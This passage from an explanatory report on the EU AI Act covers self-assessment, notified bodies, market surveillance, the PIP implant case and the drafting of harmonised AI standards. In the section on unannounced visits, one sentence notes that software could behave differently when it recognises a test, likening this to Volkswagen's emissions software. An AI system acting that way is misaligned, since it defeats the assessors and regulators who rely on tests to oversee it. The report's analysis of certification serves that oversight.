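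The AI Act partly avoids New York's problem, because a provider that uses the exemption must record its reasons and register the system. But a provider that decides its software is not on the Annex III list at all does not register it. New York also requires an outsider to do the bias test, while a provider of recruitment software in the EU will do its own test.

### What is meant to keep providers honest

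The main safeguard is the written record. The provider must keep its technical file and declaration of conformity for ten years, so a firm that exaggerates in the file leaves evidence against itself. Registration also gives the authorities a list of systems and the firms behind them.

Market surveillance authorities can then demand that evidence. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) describes how an authority that suspects a breach can obtain detailed documentation and even the system's code. The authority can order changes, take the system off the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for a provider that fails to meet its high-risk duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority. The higher of the two amounts applies, or the lower for smaller firms. An authority can also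 re-examine a claimed exemption and fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules.

Liability to victims also puts pressure on makers, but only for some harms. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a victim shows that a product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes that it was defective. This gives the maker of stroke-detection software a strong reason to assess it carefully. But victims can claim compensation under the directive only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It does not cover discrimination alone, so a rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws.

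Most of these safeguards work only if an authority has the staff to use them. The Act requires member states to give their authorities enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, data protection and fundamental rights. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate these authorities, and some missed the deadline.

Ireland shows how complicated the task is. When Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2025, it had not yet announced its national competent authority for the Act. Ten agencies and departments shared supervision of the 20 product laws in Annex I, and another nine bodies were responsible for protecting fundamental rights. Authorities for toys and medical devices already coordinate across the EU through standing groups, but Lewis and colleagues found it unclear how authorities for the Annex III areas would do so. Inspectors in different countries could therefore interpret the requirement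 for "sufficiently representative" data differently when they assess the same recruitment tool.

### The case for self-assessment

Defenders of self-assessment first argue that it costs less. In the Commission's evaluation, 34 of 56 firms and industry associations rated the cost of involving notified bodies as high or very high. Under the directive on electromagnetic interference, which lets manufacturers certify themselves, technical documentation costs between €1,000 and €10,000 per product. An AI provider has to write technical documentation either way, so self-assessment mainly saves it the notified body's fee and the wait.

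When the EU's radio equipment rules began to apply, the Commission had not yet cited about a third of the updated standards. Manufacturers without a standard to follow had to use notified bodies, which struggled with the number of requests. If the AI Act had required outside assessment for all of Annex III, the same problem could have arisen on a larger scale, with few standards and few bodies able to examine AI.

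Another argument for self-assessment is that the developer knows the system best. The emotion-recognition study supports this, since the researchers could retrain the model, replace the data and repeat the tests at will, while an outside assessor normally sees a file. But they passed the system despite measuring poor results for older people. Self-assessment is therefore likely to be better at finding faults than at deciding which faults should keep a product off the market.

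The strongest argument for relying on a maker's own assessment is that authorities check products after sale. Industry representatives told the Commission that self-declaration creates a fair market "in combination with effective market surveillance". But the Commission called surveillance insufficient in its 2026 report on the single market, according to Ashton. In 2024 authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants, up from 82 the year before. That is roughly 46,000 products a year in a union of about 450 million people. Mondaca Gherardelli (2026), writing for Orgalim, an association of technology industries that supports the existing framework, also concludes that market surveillance "is still not working as it should".

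Checks after sale may be even weaker for AI. Orgalim observes that national authorities concentrate on consumer products, whereas the typical buyers of Annex III systems are employers, banks and public bodies. An inspector can buy a toy anonymously and test it in a laboratory, but to test recruitment software she needs access through the provider or an employer. Complaints will not guide her much either, because a parent can see that a toy has broken, but a rejected applicant cannot compare her result with other people's.

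In other respects, AI providers should be easier to police than online toy sellers. They register their systems under their own names and sign contracts with their customers, and many have enough European turnover to fear a 3% fine. The marketplace figures may therefore be too pessimistic for AI providers. New York's experience is a closer comparison, and many of the firms there were established employers with reputations to protect.

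### Plans to revise the framework

The Commission's 2026 work programme grouped reviews of the New Legislative Framework, the Market Surveillance Regulation and the regulation on standards under the name European Product Act. In October, the Commission proposed changes to the regulation on standards to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

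Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law in September that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement. It mainly targets illegal imports, largely from China. Marketplace liability would change little for recruitment software, which providers typically sell directly to employers. A central authority could matter more, because Orgalim suggests that it could inspect products meant for businesses, which would fill the gap most relevant to Annex III. France has called for such an authority, and Orgalim and the employers' federation BusinessEurope support the idea, provided that it does not take over the work of national authorities.

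The other weakness that bears on AI is the framework's focus on the moment of sale. In its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022), the European Commission suggested that the law may need "a more dynamic notion of compliance". It was thinking mainly of repaired and remanufactured goods, but the full evaluation also mentions machine-learning systems that change after sale. If the revised framework required fresh checks on products that change, and legislators carried this over into the AI Act, providers under internal control could face something like the periodic audits they now escape.

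Gradual revision of the framework looks politically more likely than replacement. In a resolution, the European Parliament (2025) called the framework an effective tool for European competitiveness. In April 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, attributed the problems of market surveillance to poor enforcement rather than to the rules. The Commission planned to propose changes to the Market Surveillance Regulation before its own evaluation of the regulation was due, in the last quarter of 2026.

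## Can notified bodies examine AI systems?

The AI Act gives notified bodies wide powers to examine an AI system, but these powers are of little use to assessors who don't know what to look for. Most notified bodies built their expertise on physical products and must now show that they can also assess software trained on data.

### How a body is designated

An organisation that wants to assess AI applies to the *notifying authority* of the country where it is established. This public body evaluates applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them afterwards. The European Union's *Recital 126* (2024) summarises the main requirements as independence, competence, no conflicts of interest and suitable cybersecurity, and Article 31 contains the details.

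To be independent, a notified body must have no stake in the provider it assesses or in that provider's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, and it may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. The body also needs liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability.

To be competent, a notified body needs enough permanent staff who understand the relevant types of AI, the data behind them and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It may subcontract tests, but only if its own staff can judge the subcontractor's work. Under the Act, market surveillance authorities should have expertise in fundamental rights, but Article 31 does not mention such expertise for notified bodies. Their staff must understand the rules on bias in Article 10, which cover part of fundamental rights, but a body could meet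 the competence requirements with only engineers and product lawyers.

Notified bodies usually prove their competence through accreditation. Each member state has a single national accreditation body, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as a sovereign, non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors private certifiers. The international standards it uses are EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that audit management systems, EN ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, and EN ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products.

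Accreditors prefer EN ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act because an Annex VII assessment ends in a judgement about a particular system as well as the company that made it. The standard covers every step from gathering evidence to issuing the certificate, and someone who took no part in the evaluation must make the final decision. A notified body can still use audits and laboratory tests, but these must meet the relevant parts of the other two standards.

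A body without accreditation can submit other evidence of its competence. Either way, the European Union's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024) requires the notifying authority to tell the Commission and the other member states which activities, assessment modules and types of AI system the designation covers. The Commission and member states then have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not. The Commission can also investigate later if it doubts a body's competence.

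### What the codes cover

Bodies are always designated for particular types of AI. The Omnibus added Annex XIV to the AI Act, and this annex lists 22 codes in three families. Bodies use the codes when they apply for designation, and authorities use them when they notify the Commission.

| Family | What it describes | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that covers the system | 11, one for each law left in Section A of Annex I |
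| AIB | The biometric function | 3: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition |
| AIH | The AI technology | 8, including systems that process text, systems that process images and video, and generative AI |

The product codes start at AIP 0102 because the Omnibus removed the first law on the list, which covered machinery. To assess the stroke-detection software, a body would presumably need AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for images and video. For the stadium's face-identification software, it would need AIB 0201 and AIH 0204.

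The technology codes are meant to stop a laboratory from certifying a chatbot based on its experience with conventional statistical models. However, some codes are much broader than others. Machine learning on text, images, audio and structured data each has its own code, but a single code, AIH 0301, covers all generative AI, including every system built on a general-purpose model. Another, AIH 0401, covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. A body with experience of generated medical reports could therefore hold the same code as one that specialises in synthetic voices. This is easy to correct because the Commission can add or divide codes by delegated act.

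None of the codes covers recruitment, credit scoring or the other Annex III uses that providers assess themselves. If the Commission extended outside assessment to those uses, it would also have to create codes for them, and notified bodies would have to apply again.

### Which bodies are ready?

By early December 2026, no member state appeared to have announced a notified body designated under the AI Act. *Article 35* requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of designated bodies and their activities, so the first will be easy to identify.

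The certification company DEKRA seems to have come closest. In March 2026 it announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. All three functions now have AIB codes. DEKRA describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act. But accreditation only certifies competence, and a notifying authority still has to designate the company before it can issue certificates under Annex VII.

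Biometrics is the more urgent case, because its rules start on 2 December 2027 and there are no assessors in place from an older product law. If there is neither a full set of standards nor a notified body by then, a company can't lawfully launch new face-identification software.

Under the amended Article 43(3), bodies already notified under a Section A product law may temporarily assess AI in the products it covers without a separate designation, but they must apply for one by 28 January 2028. They qualify only if their notification under the product law included a check of their independence and their competence in AI. This may disqualify many of them at first, since an authority that designated a toy laboratory in 2012, for example, had no reason to check whether its staff understood training data.

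The Omnibus is also unclear about when this temporary power ends. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no expiry date. According to a recital, however, the power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which means it ends on the day of the application deadline. The high-risk rules for products start six months later, on 2 August 2028. If the recital is right, a body still waiting for its designation would have to stop assessing AI just as manufacturers were hurrying to meet that date. The article is the binding text and a court would probably give it more weight, but a cautious manufacturer might not rely on that.

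To speed up designation, the Omnibus lets a body submit a single application under both the AI Act and a product law, with one joint assessment. A body that works under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. This is possible only where the product law provides for a joint procedure, so it depends on further legislation or implementing rules.

Team-NB, whose members certify medical devices, expected national designation procedures to begin in early 2027 at the earliest. That would leave about a year and a half for authorities to designate bodies and for those bodies to assess the devices. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks and differences between countries, and complained that legislators had let almost two years pass largely unused. Its members would benefit from easier designation, but the dates support its concern. The European Commission has planned guidelines on the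 competences bodies need and on how to designate them.

### What an assessor can find out

If the stadium software does reach a qualified notified body, the easiest part of the assessment is reading the file, which can reveal a lot. An assessor of the art installation's emotion-recognition software could have seen from the paperwork alone that its training images were not labelled by age, sex or race, and concluded that nobody had tested it for bias.

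The audit of the quality management system covers the company's practices. The assessor can ask who approved the last update, trace a random complaint through the records, or check whether a failed test ever delayed a launch. Bodies that audit medical-device makers already do this kind of work, and their skills transfer well. But a company can follow careful procedures and still build a system that performs badly for some people.

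An assessor can use data and tests to check how the system itself performs. With access to the test data, she can calculate separate error rates for women and men or for different age groups, even if the provider reported only an average. She can also collect new images from a different stadium, in worse light, and see whether the results hold.

Even a good test supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose the assessor shows the software 3,000 faces of people who are not banned, and it raises no false alarm. A standard statistical rule, three divided by the number of trials, puts the upper limit of the false-alarm rate at about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. In a crowd of 50,000, a rate just below that limit would lead to nearly 50 innocent people being stopped at every match. The calculation assumes that the 3,000 faces resemble the crowd. If they came from one country and the visiting supporters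 come from another, the real rate could be much higher.

Engineers face the same problem with lifts, but they can use physics to generalise from their tests. If a cable holds a certain load, they know it will hold a smaller one. Nobody can reason this way about a large neural network, which may produce different results for two photographs that look alike to a person. Access to the model's parameters helps with some tests but does not reveal a rule that the assessor could check against the law. The assessor therefore has to infer from a sample of cases how the system will behave in the rest.

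The measured error rate may also stop applying after the assessment. Updates and continued learning can change the software, and even if it stays the same, the stadium may install new cameras or supporters may start wearing masks. The Act provides for periodic audits and limits certificates to four years for Annex III systems and five for products. Whether these measures are enough depends on how often the body conducts audits and whether it chooses to repeat its tests.

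### What happened with medical devices

Notified bodies have their longest record of examining complicated products on which lives depend in medical devices. The worst failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved PIP's quality system and examined its design file. Annex VII of the AI Act now requires roughly the same two checks for AI.

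PIP's file described medical-grade silicone, but the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect the company's business records or order tests of the implants. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women in dozens of countries had received PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

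Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the directive then in force to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court also held that notified bodies act to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim compensation from them.

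National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the Court of Cassation, the highest civil court, overturned that judgment in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that the company had been negligent. A woman's chance of compensation from the same notified body for the same fraud therefore depended partly on where she sued.

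The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation made such a fraud harder. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its products. The AI Act has no equivalent rule, although its Annex VII resembles module H1, whose 2008 template allows notified bodies to make unexpected visits.

That omission matters because software can be easier to swap than silicone. A provider could submit one version of a model for assessment and sell another. An assessor can easily detect a simple swap by comparing the digital fingerprint of the certified version with that of the one in use, but this would not detect software that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that reduced pollution only when it recognised an emissions test.

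The 2017 regulation also changed how notified bodies qualify, which caused a shortage. Every existing body had to apply again, and experts from the Commission and other member states joined the inspections. The first designation came in January 2019, and only about 20 bodies were ready when the regulation began to apply in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and received 1,990 certificates. Of the older certificates, 17,095 were due to expire in the first five months of 2024.

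Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody considered unsafe. In March 2023, legislators moved the medical-device deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The AI rules for products start between those two dates, so many of the same notified bodies will be finishing their postponed medical-device work when the first AI assessments arrive.

The queue for AI assessments will probably be shorter than the one for medical devices. Only products with a high-risk AI component need the extra assessment, biometrics is a small part of Annex III, and systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. But the skills are scarcer, because many employers compete for people who can test a neural network. Experience with medical devices suggests that strict entry requirements protect the quality of assessors but cause delays,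 and that legislators eventually respond by postponing the rules.

### Paid by the companies they assess

PIP chose TÜV Rheinland and paid it. According to Jacobs and colleagues, scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they examine. Even without bribery, a body known to be strict may lose clients to a more lenient one, and an assessor who has worked with a company for ten years may stop asking awkward questions.

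A notified body that certifies carelessly can lose its accreditation and its designation. The AI Act also makes it harder for a provider to shop around for a lenient body, because it bans simultaneous applications and requires a body that refuses a certificate to inform other notified bodies. These rules work better against open abuse than against mild leniency, because an accreditor checks a sample of a body's files and would have to redo the assessment to notice that the body had been too generous.

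Liability could make it expensive for notified bodies to be lenient, and Article 31's insurance requirement should ensure there is money to pay victims. But the PIP cases show that liability claims are slow and uncertain. Victims of biased software would have a harder time than the PIP patients, who at least knew they had an implant. A supporter misidentified by the stadium software would have to discover the error, show that the notified body should have found it, and rely on a national law that allows the claim.

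Rotation is meant to keep assessors from becoming too familiar with the companies they assess. Under the 2017 regulation, a lead auditor should not normally audit the same medical-device manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. EU law also generally requires banks and listed companies to change their financial auditors after ten years. The AI Act has no such rule for assessors. Introducing one would be difficult while few bodies are qualified, because a provider that had to leave its notified body might not find another.

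The most radical alternative is to use public assessors, as the Act already does for some biometric systems, such as those intended for the police. They have no clients to lose. But the same authorities must also supervise the market, and public assessment can still rely on fees. Drug companies pay most of the budget of the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates their medicines. But they can't take the same application to a more lenient agency within the EU, so their fees give them less influence.

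This suggests that the provider's freedom to choose its assessor may matter more than the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) supports the idea with an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly selected some factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it, but they reported far more truthfully under the new one, and the factories reduced their pollution.

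The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether assignment, payment or rechecking mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than bias in a face-recognition system. Still, with a central fund, providers would keep paying for assessments and the state would not have to hire its own assessors. For most biometric systems, the fund would require an amendment, because Article 43 lets the provider choose any notified body.

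## How are the AI standards written, and how far along are they?

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards to give its vaguer terms a precise meaning. So far only the standard on quality management is in force, and the others are drafts.

### How one standard reached the Official Journal

The quality management standard, EN 18286, has gone through the whole procedure, which starts with a formal request from the Commission. In May 2023, while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. The final Act differed from the proposal, so in June 2025 the Commission replaced that request, C(2023)3215, with C(2025)3871. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists the same ten subjects but follows the final articles. Each standard must have an annex that matches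 its clauses to the Act, so providers can see which requirements the presumption of conformity covers.

CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, which they were free to refuse. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts in working groups, whose experts join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials attend as observers. It said they explain the law and comment on drafts but do not vote or write. The committee keeps its working documents confidential. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman calls for more openness, which the next section discusses.

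CEN and CENELEC send each finished draft to their national members for public enquiry. The members collect comments from anyone interested and then vote. The enquiry on the quality management draft ran from autumn 2025 to the end of January 2026, and the draft failed. Too few national members voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes for the committee. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each, and the working group set aside five days in London in March for the answers that experts still disputed.

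The national members then held a formal vote on the revised text, and this time it passed. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

A published standard has legal effect only after the Commission judges that it satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover and cites it in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July and cited on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. If Parliament or a member state formally objects that a standard does not meet the requirements, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

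### The ten subjects and their drafts

The table shows the ten requested subjects and the last stage reported for each. The details come mostly from the February newsletter and a July list by Luxembourg's standards body, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Article | Standard or draft | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
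| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | With the Commission for comment before enquiry (February) |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
| Record-keeping | 12 | prEN 18229-1, prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | First with the Commission, second in enquiry (February) |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | With the Commission as part of prEN 18229-1 (February), since split off |
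| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | As for transparency |
| Accuracy | 15 | General draft, formerly prEN 18229-2; prEN 18281 on computer vision; prEN ISO/IEC 23282 on language | General draft about to go to the Commission (February) |
| Robustness | 15 | Same general draft | As above |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development (July) |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal (October) |
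| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development (July) |

Technical documentation (Article 11) has no standard of its own because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, mainly the one on quality management.

In the July list, every draft except EN 18286 was still under development. The list no longer included the general draft on accuracy and robustness, whose old number is now used for the one on transparency. The list names only major projects, so the committee may be continuing the accuracy and robustness work under another number.

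EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. A draft that entered enquiry in December 2026 and took equally long would be cited in December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems begin. Drafts that entered enquiry earlier have more time, and a draft that passes at the first attempt should be quicker. But providers need months to build a standard into their products, so even a citation in autumn 2027 would come late.

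### Why the standards are late

The original deadline was 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and the new request moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission adopted the request. A paper from the Council of the EU gives the new deadline as August 2026. Neither date was met.

One cause was that the committee began with a proposal that legislators were still rewriting. High-level disagreements about scope took up much of the early time. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported that experts often struggled to agree on which new projects to start and what each should include.

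The subject was also new. According to the preamble to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), nobody had developed detailed, verifiable test methods for risks to fundamental rights on the basis of product-safety law. Committees for older products could usually start from tests that laboratories already used. JTC 21 could not simply adopt the existing international AI standards from ISO and IEC, the two main global standards bodies, because many of them served a different purpose.

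In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to finish the key standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two of these measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21, the committee writing the standards, would complete the six most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. If a draft passed its public enquiry, the members would skip the formal vote and publish it, and JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version.

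The second measure is harder to defend. An enquiry is useful because people outside the committee find mistakes, and under this rule a standard could be published, and possibly cited, with known mistakes in it. If slightly more members had voted for the draft of EN 18286 in January, most of the 1,288 comments on it might have waited for a second edition. The Commission would still have had to assess the first edition, but it checks a text against the law, which does not replace the scrutiny that the comments provide.

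Another concern is that the drafting group was open only to people who were already active, which favours those whose employers pay for their time. A working group that receives a nearly finished text can correct it but will find it hard to change its direction. CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The failed vote on EN 18286 supports them on the last point, since the national members were evidently willing to reject a draft despite the time pressure. Delay is also a problem, because without standards each provider decides alone what the Act requires.

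### Why an existing ISO standard was not enough

The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for organisations that develop or use AI, unsuitable for Article 17's quality management requirements, citing "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in what the management system is for. Adopting the standard might have saved the committee years. It covers similar ground to Article 17, and many companies already hold certificates for it.

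The AI Act defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to people, whereas the ISO tradition treats it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the recruitment software from the earlier sections wrongly rejects 2,000 women a year. The provider estimates a 1% chance of being found out, at a cost of €1 million, so its expected loss is €10,000 a year. Correcting the model would cost €100,000. If the provider considers only risks to its own business, it's reasonable to leave the software alone. Under the AI Act, the wrongful rejections are themselves the risk, and the provider must reduce that risk however unlikely it is to be caught.

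ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess the consequences of their AI systems for individuals and society. However, each organisation considers the results in a risk assessment based on its own criteria, so a company could fully comply with the standard while accepting harms that the Act would require it to reduce.

The two systems also have different purposes. A company uses ISO/IEC 42001 to manage its AI activities responsibly in line with its own goals. Article 17 is meant to ensure that each high-risk system the provider sells complies with the Act, so the procedures it lists include reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The Joint Research Centre likewise noted that international AI standards in general focus on the organisation, while the Act focuses on the product.

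Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 still have some value. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, the draft of EN 18286 included an annex relating it to the ISO standard, so a certified company can see which procedures it can reuse. In early 2026 CEN and CENELEC were also preparing to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but they did not intend to have it cited under the Act. A buyer who sees "EN ISO/IEC 42001" on a provider's website could easily assume, wrongly, that it carries the presumption of conformity.

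### What the Commission looks for

For many products, the Commission hires outside consultants to assess harmonised standards. For AI it relies on its own staff in the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, but it uses the consultants' checklist, whose criteria it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The main criteria are:

- The standard must be consistent with EU law, and must not interpret the legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably.
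- Its wording must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Its tests must be reproducible and must show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Its requirements must concern the design and properties of the product, and not the firm's competence or resources.

The Commission tried out the checklist in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts that existed at the time. The main faults they found were in the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope. The Commission has described these faults only in general terms.

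The first fault could mean too little detail or too much. The Joint Research Centre had warned against both a few months earlier, since a provider can't work out what to do from vague requirements, and a long list of abstract ones is worse. The second fault matters because the standards' subjects overlap. For example, a provider that tests recruitment software for bias is dealing with the standards on risk, data, bias and accuracy at once, and a question goes unanswered if each standard leaves it to another. The 2025 request therefore discourages chains of cross-references and forbids claiming that a standard covers a legal requirement when it only refers to another standard that does.

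The checklist was written with physical products in mind, and AI standards fit it unevenly. EN 18286 clearly does not meet the last criterion, because the whole standard is about the firm. The Commission had little choice but to cite it, since Article 17 itself regulates the firm and the request expressly allows "process-based" specifications.

How well product-style standards fit Articles 9 to 15 depends on the subject. Logging is close to an ordinary product requirement. The Joint Research Centre suggested that a standard could list the minimum information every system must record, such as times, software versions and users' actions, and an inspector can check whether a system records it. Accuracy is harder to standardise. The Centre doubted that a standard could set the right measure and threshold for every high-risk system, and expected it to cover how providers choose them and what evidence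 they need to justify the choice. It took a similar view of human oversight.

A rule about choosing a threshold can be objectively verifiable in the sense that two auditors will probably agree on whether the provider set its threshold before testing, explained it and recorded the result. But they may disagree on whether the threshold was adequate. One provider could accept a gap of 3 percentage points between men's and women's error rates and another a gap of 10, and both could comply with the same standard. The standard for the toy truck sets the threshold itself, by fixing the size of the cylinder.

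Process standards already have a place in conformity assessment. ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission has cited its European version. But when a device is risky, a notified body questions the manufacturer's criteria, whereas a provider of recruitment software sets its criteria and then assesses itself against them. Outside review matters more as a standard leaves more to the provider's judgement.

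### What the risk management draft asks of a provider

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, leaves some decisions to judgement in practice. According to the February newsletter, it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, with explicit attention to vulnerable people. It also contains methods for determining whether a provider's measures can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

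A provider of recruitment software would have to ask who could be harmed and how. It might find that the software ranks older applicants lower because the training data came from companies that mostly hired young people. It would then choose a remedy (such as new training data), test whether it works, and keep monitoring the software after sale.

But the provider would still have to decide when to stop reducing the gap. Suppose the new data halves the gap between older and younger applicants, and removing the rest would make the rankings noticeably less accurate for everyone. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but sets no figure. The draft's methods can make the provider's reasoning more orderly, but a general standard for all high-risk systems is unlikely to contain a figure for age gaps in recruitment. The request would allow a more specific standard,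 since it permits specifications for particular sectors, but the main drafts are general.

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias in datasets and bias that results from the design of the algorithm, but only where the provider or deployer did not intend it. This scope is unclear in some cases. If an employer asks for software that marks down long career breaks, it intends the criterion but may not intend the effect, which is that more women are rejected. Whether the draft applies depends on whether the criterion or the effect counts as the bias. Equality law may forbid the practice in any case, but a provider that relied on the standard alone could miss the problem.

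### If the standards fail

If standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own rules, called common specifications. Following them gives a provider a presumption of conformity, as following a cited standard does. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so they are harder to ignore than standards. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

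The Commission may use this power only if it has asked for a standard and the request has failed, for example because the standards bodies refused it, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that deals insufficiently with fundamental rights. It must also be the case that no suitable standard has been cited and none is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. The deadline has passed, so the argument would be about what counts as a reasonable time.

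The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to use the power. It preferred to support JTC 21 and said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

There are good reasons for this reluctance. To write common specifications, the Commission would need the expertise that the committee has spent five years gathering, and if it announced them now, companies might stop paying their experts to work on the standards. On the other hand, officials would be publicly responsible for the specifications, and everyone could read them for free.

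Guidance is quicker but weaker, because it carries no presumption of conformity. It would help a provider of recruitment software, which assesses itself in any case. But the maker of the stadium's face-identification software, or of a toy with an AI safety component, would still need a notified body, because only standards or common specifications can remove that requirement.

The Commission can also accept part of a standard by citing it with a restriction that excludes the inadequate clauses. Providers then have to find their own solution for the excluded part. This may be the most likely outcome for drafts that are sound on process but vague on testing.

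The request expires on 28 February 2027. If drafts are unfinished then, the Commission will presumably have to extend it or issue a third one.

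## Who answers for standards written by private bodies?

In October 2026 the quality management standard EN 18286, which private experts had drafted in confidence, acquired legal effect throughout the EU. Elected politicians had approved the AI Act, but no parliament had voted on the standard. Few people object when this procedure sets the size of a test cylinder for toys, but critics object when it produces rules on bias or human oversight, because such rules can determine how much unfairness the law tolerates. They consider this a political choice and think whoever makes it should work in public and answer to voters or a court.

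If the bias standard allowed a recruitment tool's error rates for men and women to differ by up to 5 percentage points, a provider that met that limit could claim the presumption of conformity, even though Parliament and the Council never discussed the number. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter to the Commission's president, accepts that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

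The complaint is older than the AI Act. In *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018), ECOS, the coalition that represents environmental interests in standards work, warned of the risk of delegating political decisions and wanted the Commission to have more control.

### Meroni and the limits of delegation

The legal form of the objection comes from a dispute about scrap iron. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two bodies established under Belgian private law run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap. The bodies calculated the levies steelmakers had to pay. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment, which the Court of Justice annulled in 1958.

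The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy, or free the delegate from duties that bind the institution itself. The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and publish certain data, while the two scrap bodies did neither.

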